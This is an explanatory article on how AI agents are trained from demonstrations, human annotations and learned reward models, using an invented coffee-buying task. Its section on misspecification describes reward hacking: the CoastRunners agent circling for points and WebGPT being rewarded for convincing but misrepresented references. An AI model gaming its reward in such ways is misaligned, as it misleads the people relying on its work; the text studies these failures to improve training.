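# Reward-Model Feedback Pipelines for AI Agents: Demonstrations, Annotation and the Failure of Learned Rewards

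## What a feedback pipeline for an agent consists of

A feedback pipeline is a procedure for training an AI agent on tasks whose goal people can recognise but cannot easily write down as a formula. People or programs first show the agent how to do the task. People or other models then judge the agent's own attempts, a reward model learns to predict those judgements, and developers train the agent to earn high scores from it. The version with human judges is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. The early work dealt with simulated robots and video games. Developers now apply much the same procedure to language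 models that browse the web and operate computers.

### Agents, trajectories and returns

An agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions in an environment, such as a web browser, a desktop or a robot's surroundings. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$ (e.g. a screenshot or the text of a page) and picks an action $a_t$ (e.g. a click or a typed word). The environment then changes and returns the next observation. The agent picks actions according to its policy $\pi$, where $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of action $a_t$ given $h_t$, the history of its observations and actions so far.

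*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop where researchers test agents. The observation is the current page together with the instruction. The policy is a language model that reads the history and writes an action such as `click[buy now]`. Training the agent means adjusting the model's weights. A language model can also do the scoring in this loop. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions using one to estimate how good a situation is.

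A trajectory $\tau = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots)$ is the record of one attempt. The reward $r_t$ is a number for each step, and the return adds the rewards up:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with this number as the guide: it changes $\pi$ so as to raise the average return over the trajectories that $\pi$ produces. (The notation follows Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, slightly simplified.)

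For computer tasks, the sum of rewards often has only one term. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) gave their desktop agents no reward until the end of an attempt, then based the reward on one yes-or-no verdict. A vision-language model (a model that reads images as well as text) looked at the last screenshot and judged whether the task was complete. Every click in the attempt, good or bad, therefore received the same feedback.

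What appears on the screen can also differ from what is true in the environment. An order can be in a shop's database without appearing in any screenshot. The agent works only from observations, and very often the grader does too.

### Why designers learn a reward instead of writing one

In textbook reinforcement learning, the designer writes the reward function by hand. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the standard example of how this goes wrong, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the players' informal goal, and included the game in an internal racing benchmark.

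The trained agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race. It steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way up the track.

Training had worked. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward given along the way to make a task easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they take a particular mathematical form. Here the points did change the optimal policy, making circling the best way to score, so a better learning algorithm would only have made the agent better at circling.

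A designer could fix the reward formula for a boat race by rewarding the agent for crossing the finish line. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives harder cases, such as a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would indicate a clean table. Desktop software has a similar problem, since most applications give no machine-readable sign that the user's task is complete.

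OpenAI suggested demonstrations as one way round this. Almost any human player would head for the finish, so an agent that copied human players would too. But somebody has to be able to demonstrate the task. Kaufmann and colleagues add that an agent that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine, and that many different reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations. Judging a behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Without demonstrations or a hand-written reward function, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips by having people compare about 900 pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour.

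People can't realistically assign every reward themselves, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much to watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. A reward model supplied the rewards for the rest by predicting what a person would have thought, which made it practical to train on human judgement.

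Designers don't need a learned reward model for every task. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses exact matching to grade problems with one fixed answer and test cases to grade code. It uses learned reward models for the remaining tasks, such as free-form answers and search.

### The pipeline as a loop

Put in the order in which developers build it, the pipeline looks like this:

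1. Demonstrators carry out tasks while software records what they see and do.
2. Imitation learning trains a first policy to reproduce those actions, usually by minimising the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid h)$ over the demonstrated steps, which makes the demonstrator's choice at each step more probable.
3. The agent attempts tasks with this policy and leaves new trajectories behind.
4. Annotators judge the trajectories. They may pick the better of two, mark success or failure, label single steps, or score the attempt against a list of criteria.
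5. Developers fit a reward model to the annotations, penalising it for wrong predictions of the annotators' judgements.
6. Developers optimise the agent against the reward model's score, by reinforcement learning or by sampling several attempts and keeping the one with the highest score.
7. The agent now behaves differently, so annotators judge a fresh batch of trajectories and the process returns to step 5.

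Not every system has all seven parts. Christiano and colleagues had no demonstrations and started from a random policy, then ran the last three parts at the same time. Trajectories went to the annotators, comparisons to the reward model, and updated rewards back to the agent. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) follows the same scheme in four repeated phases. A random start can work in an Atari game, where pressing buttons at random has some effect. It is very unlikely to work for a language model in a browser, so demonstrations come first. Sumyk and Kosovan describe imitation followed by reinforcement learning as the typical order for computer-use agents. Imitation works well on short tasks, but on long ones small errors compound and the agent has few examples of how to recover.

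Step 7 is the most tempting to skip because it requires paying annotators throughout training. Christiano and colleagues tested skipping it by collecting all their comparisons at the start. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The comparisons came from a program that read the game's true score, so annotator error did not cause this. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from an early agent's clumsy play, and the later agent maximised that part.

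### WebGPT, an early complete specimen

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) combined nearly all of these parts in *WebGPT* at OpenAI. They trained GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, to answer open-ended questions by searching the web in a text-only browser. Most questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question, the visible part of the page and its own past actions. It then had to issue one command: search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase, quote a passage or stop. The quoted passages became the references for the final answer.

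GPT-3 could not use this browser without being trained on its commands, so contractors provided demonstrations. They answered questions in a graphical version of the browser that gave them essentially the same information and actions as the model. The team collected 6,209 demonstrations, which took about 15 minutes each.

Annotators compared two answers to the same question. They read each answer with its references, rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then judged which answer was more useful overall. Training used only this last judgment, recorded as better, worse or equal. Each comparison took about ten minutes, over a hundred times as long as the video-clip comparisons of 2017, and the team collected 21,548 of them. That implies about 3,600 hours of comparing, on top of about 1,550 hours of demonstrating. The data came from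 56 contractors, most of them with a degree, and the busiest five supplied about half of it. Two annotators looking at the same pair agreed 73% of the time.

Nakano and colleagues then used the data in four ways. They first trained a policy to browse by imitating the demonstrations. To make the reward model, they modified a copy of that policy to output a single number and trained it on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to optimise the browsing policy against the reward model's score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation policy. The alternative was best-of-n selection, which required no further training. The model answered the same question 4, 16 or 64 times, and they kept the answer that the reward model scored highest.

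Imitation plus best-of-64 worked best. With the largest model, annotators preferred its answers to those of plain imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n added little to best-of-n alone. Annotators preferred the best model's answers to the human demonstrators' in 56% of comparisons, and to the top-voted Reddit answers in 69%. The comparison with demonstrators is more reliable, because they and the model both gave references and wrote in a similar style, whereas Reddit answers look different and were often written with little effort.

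This result is not general evidence against reinforcement learning. Best-of-64 uses 64 browsing sessions per question where reinforcement learning uses one, so it can visit many more websites and choose an answer with hindsight. Nakano and colleagues offer another explanation that matters more for what follows. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so its scores may have been more reliable for best-of-n selection than for reinforcement learning, which can lead the agent to behave in ways absent from the reward model's training data. A good part of the gap they first saw between imitation and reinforcement learning also disappeared when they tuned the imitation policy more carefully.

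Agents in 2026 can do more than WebGPT, which could only search, read and quote. They read screenshots of whole desktops and click, type and drag in ordinary software, so they can place orders and change files. Programs grade them by inspecting the application's data if somebody has written such a check, and models grade them otherwise. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scores screenshots against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task, and reports separately on the agent's steps and the result.

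### A wrong score, and an agent that profits from it

The boat race contains two failures, misspecification and reward hacking. The reward was misspecified because it ranked circling above finishing, and the researchers wanted the opposite. This flaw was in the score before anyone trained an agent on it. Reward hacking refers to the agent's behaviour, which earned a high proxy reward (the score it trained on) but did not increase the true reward (what the researchers wanted, a finished race).

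A reward can be wrong for a long time without causing problems. People play CoastRunners with the same scoring and mostly race, and a weaker agent might never have discovered that circling in the lagoon scores points. Normal-looking behaviour is therefore poor evidence that a reward is right, since a more capable agent can expose an existing error. An agent can also hack a reward without intending to or knowing that anything is wrong. In CoastRunners, training made circling more likely because it scored points.

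Learned rewards, such as WebGPT's, have the same weakness. WebGPT's annotators did no research of their own and checked only whether the quoted passages supported the answer. This is quicker than checking whether the answer is true, but a supported answer can still be false. Nakano and colleagues point out that this rewards a model for choosing references that annotators will find convincing, even when they misrepresent the evidence. The reward is therefore misspecified, but it is much less clear whether WebGPT hacked it. The team saw early signs, such as answers that went along with the assumptions in a question, but did not show that the reward was the cause.

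### One task to carry forward

The example used below is an invented task: "Buy the cheapest 500 g bag of organic coffee and add nothing else." The shop sells two 500 g organic bags, at £6.40 and £7.20, a 250 g organic bag at £3.90, and a non-organic 500 g bag at £4.80. At checkout it adds a £2 pack of paper filters unless the buyer unticks a box.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task correctly. For example, a shopper searches for organic coffee, sorts by price, skips the two cheaper bags because one is too small and the other isn't organic, adds the £6.40 bag to the basket, unticks the filters and pays. The recording pairs each screen with the action she took on it, but it doesn't include her reasons unless someone asks her to write them down.

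For a comparison, an annotator sees two attempts by the agent. In the first, it buys only the £7.20 bag. In the second, it buys the £6.40 bag and the filters. She has to choose one and probably picks the first, though a colleague might disagree. Both attempts failed, but the label "first is better" does not record that.

A step label judges a single action. Sorting by price is a good step. Opening the page for the 250 g bag and adding it to the basket is a bad one, as is pressing "pay" with the box still ticked. Good steps don't guarantee a good result. If the shop requires a login the agent was never given, the agent can do everything right and still fail to buy the coffee. Rosset and colleagues would give such an attempt full marks for process but record the outcome as a failure.

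A false success is a failed attempt that the grader accepts. Suppose the agent buys the right bag but leaves the box ticked, and the last screen reads "Thank you for your order" without listing the items. A judge given only this screen and the instruction, like the one Sumyk and Kosovan used, cannot detect the extra filters. *VeriCUA* (2026) attributes the general problem to recorded screens leaving out part of the environment's real state. Checking the shop's own records would reveal two items on the order, and *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) grades this way, using the database and an audit log and never the transcript. Where there is no database to check, Rosset and colleagues review the whole trajectory a second time only to look for things the user never asked for, because no rubric written in advance can list them all.

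The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct purchase, does less damage. Sumyk and Kosovan note that missed successes mainly make rewards rarer and learning slower, while false successes reinforce the wrong behaviour. An agent rewarded for the order with the filters becomes more likely to leave the box ticked next time.

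## Collecting demonstrations

An agent learns very little about shopping from one recording of one person buying coffee, so developers collect thousands of demonstrations. Much of the work is deciding which tasks to record, who should do them and which recordings to keep. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this work in detail for desktop computers. Its dataset, AgentNet, contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu (a version of Linux), averaging 18.6 steps each. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar effort for robot arms, which gathered 76,000 successful demonstrations in homes, offices and laboratories.

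### Choosing tasks and people

Demonstrators who choose their own tasks tend to pick easy, familiar ones. If designers assign every task, people end up struggling with software they don't know. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues picked about 200 widely used applications and websites, set a limit for each, and let the annotators choose among them or take ideas from YouTube tutorials. They asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and rejected any with fewer than five.

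Khazatsky and colleagues had software choose tasks at random so that the data wouldn't lean towards easy tasks and nearby objects. A collector wheeled the robot to a new place and typed in every task the scene allowed, and the software picked one for each attempt. It also occasionally prompted the collector to move a camera, change the lighting or add an object. Collectors moved on after about 20 minutes, and in this way 50 people covered 564 scenes in 52 buildings.

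That variety seems worth the trouble. Khazatsky and colleagues compared robots trained on two subsets of 7,362 demonstrations each, one from only 20 scenes and the other drawn at random from the whole dataset. The robots trained on the varied subset did better when the researchers added distracting objects or swapped the object to be handled. The test was small, covering three tasks, but it held the amount of data fixed.

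AgentNet's 634 annotators were students, employees of annotation companies and workers from Prolific, a crowd-work site. They recorded roughly ten tasks an hour, compared with about four for WebGPT's contractors. The annotation took six months and cost about $20,000. Adding written reasoning brought the total to about $32,000, or $1.40 per task. DROID's robot demonstrations last only about 17 seconds each, but collecting 350 hours of them took 18 robots and a year.

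Demonstrations also reflect people's work habits. Wang and colleagues note that annotators may not know the most efficient way to do a task, such as using a keyboard shortcut or writing a short script. Informed consent also skews the sample, because it leaves out people who decline after hearing the privacy risks.

### From a screen recording to training examples

AgentNet's recording tool runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It captures screen video, every mouse and keyboard event, and the accessibility tree (a machine-readable list of the buttons, fields and text on display). One task can produce thousands of events, most of them tiny mouse movements. Software merges the events into actions an agent could take. For example, a run of key presses becomes one typed phrase, and the movement before a click becomes part of the click.

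Each action then needs a matching screenshot. Wang and colleagues find the point where the mouse began to move and take the last visibly different frame before that point. In a frame from the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the button, so a model trained on that frame could learn to click wherever the pointer is. An agent starting from a fresh screen would not have that hint.

The recording still lacks the shopper's reasons. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write them afterwards. The model compared the screens before and after each action, flagged wrong or redundant actions, and wrote reasoning for the rest, including remarks on earlier mistakes. It also rewrote vague task descriptions. The reasoning made a large difference. A model trained on about 27,000 trajectories of screens and actions alone completed 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld,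 a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks with scripts that check the result. In a separate comparison on less data, replacing shorter reasoning with the longer, reflective kind raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%.

Annotators first review their own recordings, which stay on their computers until they upload them. Reviewers then reject recordings that contain private information and grade the others on how clear, varied and complex the tasks are. They don't require a flawless performance. Earlier projects did, and Wang and colleagues argue that this left agents without examples of noticing and correcting an error.

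### Training by imitation

Imitation learning turns each recorded step into a prediction exercise. (Developers can also use demonstrations to infer a reward, which is a different procedure.) Given the instruction $g$ and the history $h_t$, the model has to produce the written reasoning $z_t$, if there is any, and then the demonstrator's action $a_t$. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the loss for a demonstration of $T$ steps is

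$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log \pi_\theta(z_t, a_t \mid g, h_t)$$

A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigns the recorded reasoning and action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1.

The mask $m_t$ is 1 for steps the agent should copy and 0 for steps it shouldn't. A step with mask 0 stays in the history of later steps, which makes imperfect demonstrations usable. Suppose the shopper puts the 250 g bag in her basket by mistake and then takes it out. If the first action has mask 0 and the second has mask 1, the agent practises removing a wrong bag without practising adding one. But the masked step contributes nothing to the loss, so training gives the agent no direct signal that adding the bag was bad.

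### Video without recorded actions

The internet holds far more video of people using computers than anyone could pay to record. The difficulty is that a video shows the screens $o_t$ without the actions $a_t$, and the loss needs both. OpenAI's Video PreTraining, a 2022 project on the game Minecraft, filled in the actions by inference. Contractors first played for roughly 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse. The researchers used these logs to train an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action at step $t$ from the frames before and after it:

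$$p(a_t \mid o_1, \ldots, o_T)$$

Identifying the action taken in a video is easier than deciding what to do, because the later frames show what the action did. The researchers then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video and trained an agent by imitation on the labelled video.

Each extra hour of video costs almost nothing, and coverage is as wide as whatever people post. However, an error in inferring an action becomes a wrong label, and some desktop actions leave little trace (copying text with a shortcut changes nothing on the screen). Videos also come without an instruction, so somebody has to guess the person's goal. For robots, Khazatsky and colleagues point out that recordings of observations with their actions can't easily be scraped from the internet in the first place.

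### Copying a stronger model

Developers can also have an existing agent produce the demonstrations, which removes the human labour and keeps an exact record of actions, but quality is a problem. *WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's computer-use model as the teacher, running it 16 times on each of 1,326 web tasks with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. The original set had 2,111 tasks, but the rest were dropped because websites had changed, broken or begun to block robots. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, judged 13,338 of the roughly 21,000 attempts successful.

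He and colleagues found that fewer than half of the steps in the successful attempts were correct. An agent can click the wrong link, go back, scroll past the answer twice and still complete the task. Most earlier projects would have trained on these attempts as they were, and the ordinary imitation loss would have given every step equal weight.

o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, graded all 267,000 steps. For each step, it received the task, the earlier actions and the current screenshot, with a mark where the click would land and an enlarged view of that spot. It described the proposed action, judged whether it would help, compared it with alternatives, and gave it a score from 0 to 10. Scrolling loses points if the answer is already on the screen. Repairing an earlier mistake is supposed to score above 5. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for scores above 5 and 0 otherwise.

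He and colleagues then trained 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. Their main test was WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live sites such as Amazon and GitHub. The 7B student completed 47.0% of tasks in the headline result, against 30.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open computer-use agent of similar size. When they ran every task four times, the student's completion rate fell to 43.4%. The results below are from those repeated runs, in percent with 95% confidence intervals.

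| Benchmark | Student, all steps | Student, correct steps | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 32.6 ± 3.5 | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 30.0 ± 3.3 | 69.2 ± 3.4 |
| Mind2Web-Live | 14.8 ± 6.2 | 17.2 ± 4.6 | 18.1 ± 6.0 | 50.3 ± 8.5 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 12.3 ± 3.9 | 17.0 ± 5.7 | 14.6 ± 4.5 | 48.5 ± 6.3 |

The most informative comparison is between the student trained on all steps and the one trained only on correct steps, since both learned from successful attempts by the same teacher. Filtering discarded about half of the training steps and added about 11 points on WebVoyager. The 7B gains on the two Mind2Web benchmarks are within the error bars, although the 32B student gained more there (from 14.5% to 23.8% on Online-Mind2Web, in single attempts). The lead over UI-TARS is harder to interpret because the training tasks came from the training portions of WebVoyager and Mind2Web,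 so the student had practised on tasks much like those in the test. Even with that practice, it didn't beat UI-TARS on Mind2Web-Live.

He and colleagues also had o4-mini write reasoning for each action. In five of six comparisons, students trained with this reasoning did slightly or clearly worse on a single attempt, but in all six they were more likely to succeed at least once in four attempts. The evidence for written reasoning is more mixed here than in AgentNet, possibly because o4-mini was prompted to find a rationale for the action it was given, even a poor one. The resulting text is a plausible justification and may have little to do with why the teacher acted.

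Synthetic data also has limited coverage, because the success filter leaves fewer examples of tasks the teacher finds hard. The student stayed well below its teacher on all three benchmarks. The graders are also fallible, and a person agreed with o4-mini on 73 of 100 sampled steps. GPT-4o judged both the training data and the final tests, so the kinds of failure it tends to mistake for success could enter the training data and later raise the student's test scores.

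He et al. don't report what the method costs, but it needs a model call for every step of every attempt they keep. To reduce the cost, they trained a 7B grader, StepRM, on 200,000 of o4-mini's scores. With StepRM's filtering, the 32B student did about as well as with o4-mini's, but the 7B student did somewhat worse on all three benchmarks.

### Why small errors grow

Better data lowers the chance of a mistake at each step, but even a low error rate can still make most long runs fail. If an agent makes an unrecoverable error on 1% of steps, its chance of getting through 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. For 90% of runs to get through, the error rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

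This calculation assumes that the agent is equally reliable everywhere, which flatters imitation. The agent trained on histories that the demonstrator produced. After a mistake it faces a screen the demonstrator never reached, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and so on. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total cost over $T$ steps. If the agent $\pi$ disagrees with the demonstrator $\pi^*$ with probability $\epsilon$, measured on the demonstrator's own states, then

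$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$T$ is squared because the agent might first go wrong at any of $T$ steps, each with a chance of about $\epsilon$, and a mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. Doubling the length of a task therefore quadruples the possible damage. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the damage can reach all 100 steps, so 99% accuracy on the demonstrations does not guarantee that the agent gets any step right.

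The bound is a worst case. Some problems do reach quadratic growth, so nobody can improve the bound in general, but growth may be much slower in a given web shop. A shop with a visible "remove" button, for example, lets a competent agent undo most of its errors.

Wang and colleagues found that small details that should make no difference can change what an imitation-trained agent does. They ran one of their models 16 times on OSWorld with the randomness in its choices switched off. The starting conditions were almost identical, differing in details such as the system date. The model solved about 20% of tasks in a single run, but 39% at least once in the 16 runs.

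### Corrective labels

The natural remedy is to ask the demonstrator what to do in the situations the agent reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger first trains an agent by ordinary imitation. The agent then attempts the task, and the demonstrator states what she would have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds her answers to the data already collected, trains a new agent on the full dataset, and repeats the cycle. At the end, the developers keep the agent that does best in validation.

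In the coffee example, an early agent puts the 250 g bag in the basket and goes to the checkout. No clean demonstration contains the resulting screen. The shopper labels it with the correct action, "remove item", without having to make the mistake herself.

With enough rounds, and under some technical conditions on the loss, Ross and colleagues show that at least one of the resulting agents satisfies

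$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

$\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error any single policy could achieve over all the situations visited in $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can always recover within a step or two, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. With $u = 2$, $T = 100$ and $\epsilon_N = 0.01$, the main term is 2, compared with 100 under the earlier bound. The two error rates are not quite comparable, since $\epsilon_N$ includes messier situations and may well be higher.

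DAgger can't help the agent recover from a mistake that even the expert can't fix. A wrong bag in the basket takes one click to remove. But once the agent has paid for an order that includes the filters, the shopper can't undo it from the thank-you page, and $u$ can be as large as $T$. More corrective labels can only make the agent less likely to place that order.

The expert has to keep judging situations the agent reached, round after round, in software held in exactly the state the agent left it. AgentNet, DROID and WebSTAR all record the demonstrator's own path instead. The masked mistakes in AgentNet and WebSTAR are a substitute that takes less expert effort, because they show recoveries, but only from the mistakes of an annotator or a teacher model, and a weaker student will make different ones. Reinforcement learning also trains the agent on situations it reaches itself, using a score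 in place of the expert's answers.

### Copying the wrong cue

An agent can also predict the demonstrator's actions very well for bad reasons. For example, a car might have a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of her driving, the light is an excellent predictor of braking. An agent that learns "brake when the light is on" will have a low imitation loss but will never start to brake, because the light only comes on after somebody has braked. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan and colleagues, 2019) named this problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the policy attending to features that correlate with the expert's actions without causing them. Such a policy scores well on recorded data but performs poorly once it has to act.

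*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common version of this problem that involves no dashboard, in which policies that see the past learn to repeat the previous action. People often scroll several times in a row, so "scroll if you just scrolled" predicts their behaviour well, but an agent that follows it may scroll past the coffee to the bottom of the page. Computer-use agents seem vulnerable to this. He and colleagues' student model, for instance, received the text of all its past actions but only the latest screenshot. They didn't test for copying, so whether it affected their results is unknown. AgentNet's raw recordings contained a related misleading cue, the pointer resting on the button, which the researchers removed by hand.

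More demonstrations of the same kind don't fix causal confusion, because the misleading cue is just as predictive in the new ones, so something has to break the correlation. De Haan and colleagues trained a policy that could rely on different sets of candidate causes, then used trials in the environment to find out which set worked. They tested this only in simplified settings where they had added the misleading cue themselves. Pfrommer and colleagues varied the starting state to identify features the policy should ignore, and tested this on two small simulated control problems. DAgger's labels should also help, since an agent that keeps scrolling past the right product will collect many labels that give clicking as the correct action.

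### What successful demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations that go smoothly contain few dead ends, so an agent trained on them has few examples to follow when it reaches one. Wang and colleagues found that raising the limit from 50 to 100 steps helped their agents little. Many tasks didn't need the extra steps, but agents also wasted them in repetitive loops and often failed to recognise their own mistakes or know when to stop. Similarly, in a study by He and colleagues, the student ran out of steps on 65% of tasks involving questions about technical documentation, against 28% for the teacher.

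Failed attempts are often available but go unused. Khazatsky and colleagues released about 16,000 recordings of failed robot attempts with DROID but left them out of their own training. Plain imitation cannot learn from failures because it can only make the recorded actions more likely. To learn from a failure, an agent needs a judgement of what went wrong.

### Checking a demonstration set

The number of trajectories is a poor measure of coverage. WebSTAR's 13,338 trajectories come from 1,326 tasks, about ten per task, while AgentNet's 22,625 are separate tasks. Task counts also depend on how a task is defined. DROID's "86 tasks" are 86 verbs in the instructions, so opening a drawer and opening an oven count as one. A better check is to list the situations the agent will meet in use, including awkward ones such as a sold-out product or an expired login, and look for those with few or no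 examples.

A few people who record many demonstrations can skew a dataset toward their own habits. Before final screening, 30 people at one company had supplied 5,000 of AgentNet's 24,095 recordings, while 294 Prolific workers had supplied 1,218. If those 30 people all sort by price before reading the labels, the agent may learn to do the same. Developers can test for this by leaving all of some people's recordings out of training and measuring the imitation loss on them. If the loss is much higher than on new recordings from people who were in the training set, the model has probably learned personal style. The same test works when the demonstrations come from teacher models.

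Unstated constraints are harder to find because the demonstrator obeys them without comment. Our shopper unticks the filters because she was told to add nothing else. If the instruction had been only "buy the cheapest 500 g bag of organic coffee", the same click would look like a quirk, and a model writing her reasoning afterwards would supply a motive whether or not it was hers. Developers can check for unstated constraints by giving the written instruction to a second person who hasn't seen the recording. If that person completes the task differently, either the instruction leaves something out or the task allows more than one answer, and the developers should decide which before they train on the demonstration.

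Finally, somebody other than the demonstrator should confirm that the task succeeded. In DROID, the person operating the robot marked the attempt as a success, which is convenient and probably accurate for a task like closing a drawer. But a shopper who forgot the tick box would report success in good faith, so her recording needs the same check against the shop's records as the agent's own attempts.

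## Annotating what agents do

An annotation is a judgement attached to something the agent did. Before anyone annotates the coffee-buying agent's attempts, developers have to decide who the annotators will be, what they will see, how much of an attempt they will judge at once and how to handle disagreements. These decisions determine how much the annotations cost and limit what a reward model can learn from them.

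### How much to judge at once

| Unit | A label in the coffee task | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of attempts | The £7.20 bag alone beats the £6.40 bag with filters | Easy to give | Carries little information, and both attempts may have failed |
| Whole attempt | Failed | Closest to what the user cares about | Doesn't locate the mistake |
| Single step | Pressing "pay" with the box ticked was wrong | Locates the mistake | Slow and tedious |
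| Rubric item | Right bag: 5 points of 5. Nothing else bought: 0 of 2 | Gives partial credit, with reasons | Depends on a good rubric |

People find comparisons easier than ratings. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rating has no fixed reference point, so an annotator who has just watched ten terrible attempts may overrate a mediocre one. In a comparison, each attempt is the reference point for the other. But the two attempts have to be reasonably alike, and one label gives so little information that a reward model can easily learn to reward the wrong feature. The comparison in the table, for example, doesn't show whether the annotator disliked the filters or the higher total price.

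Many projects let annotators declare a tie or drop the pair when neither attempt is better. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of agents that book rides, allowed a tie when neither attempt was clearly more efficient, and its two annotators agreed with each other 78.3% of the time. A computed efficiency score agreed with them much less often (52.2% and 60.9%), so it could not replace their judgments.

Labeling a whole attempt as a success or failure misdescribes many of its steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), two experts labeled each of 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts by tool-using agents. They gave a step +1 if it helped, -1 if it was wrong or harmful, and 0 if it was reasonable but achieved little, such as following a sensible link to a dead page. On one of the four task sets, 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, and on another, 14% of the steps in successful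 attempts were incorrect.

The share of correct steps is also an unreliable score. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make mistakes.

Labelling every step is expensive. *CUARewardBench* (2025) labels only the critical steps, 346 actions in 272 attempts, and deliberately includes bad actions from successful attempts and good actions from failed ones. A cheaper alternative is to ask annotators several questions about the whole attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had six experts record success, unwanted side effects and repetitive loops separately, so an agent that bought unrequested products would be flagged for side effects whether or not it was marked successful.

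### What annotators see and who they are

In *AgentRewardBench*, expert annotators saw screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning. The reasoning can explain an odd click, but it may also make a bad one sound sensible. Restricting what annotators see is riskier. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an agent from 2017 that learned behaviour that looked good only from the annotators' camera angle.

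Annotators who see the whole recording also judge with hindsight. Opening the page for the £6.40 bag looks like a wasted step to someone who knows the bag is sold out, but it was the right step for an agent that didn't know. Whoever writes the guidelines has to specify whether to judge a step by what the agent knew at the time or by how it turned out, because annotators will otherwise choose for themselves.

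Experience with the software helps too, and most of these projects use graduate students or professionals. The annotators for *OSReward* (2026) tried out the applications first, and three of them judged each attempt independently. The work took roughly 800 hours in total. Annotators' time is the main expense in all of these projects. *MAADBench* (2026) calculates that annotators on an earlier project needed about 27.5 minutes per trajectory, or $9 at an assumed $20 an hour. For very long computer tasks, the vendor that supplied *AgentHorizon* (2026) reported spending four hours to design and record each task, 1.7 hours on a first review and another 15 minutes to classify the mistakes.

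### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who agree on 80% of attempts may both be reading carefully, or they may both be rejecting almost everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of attempts on which they agree. $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same acceptance rate but decided independently of the other.

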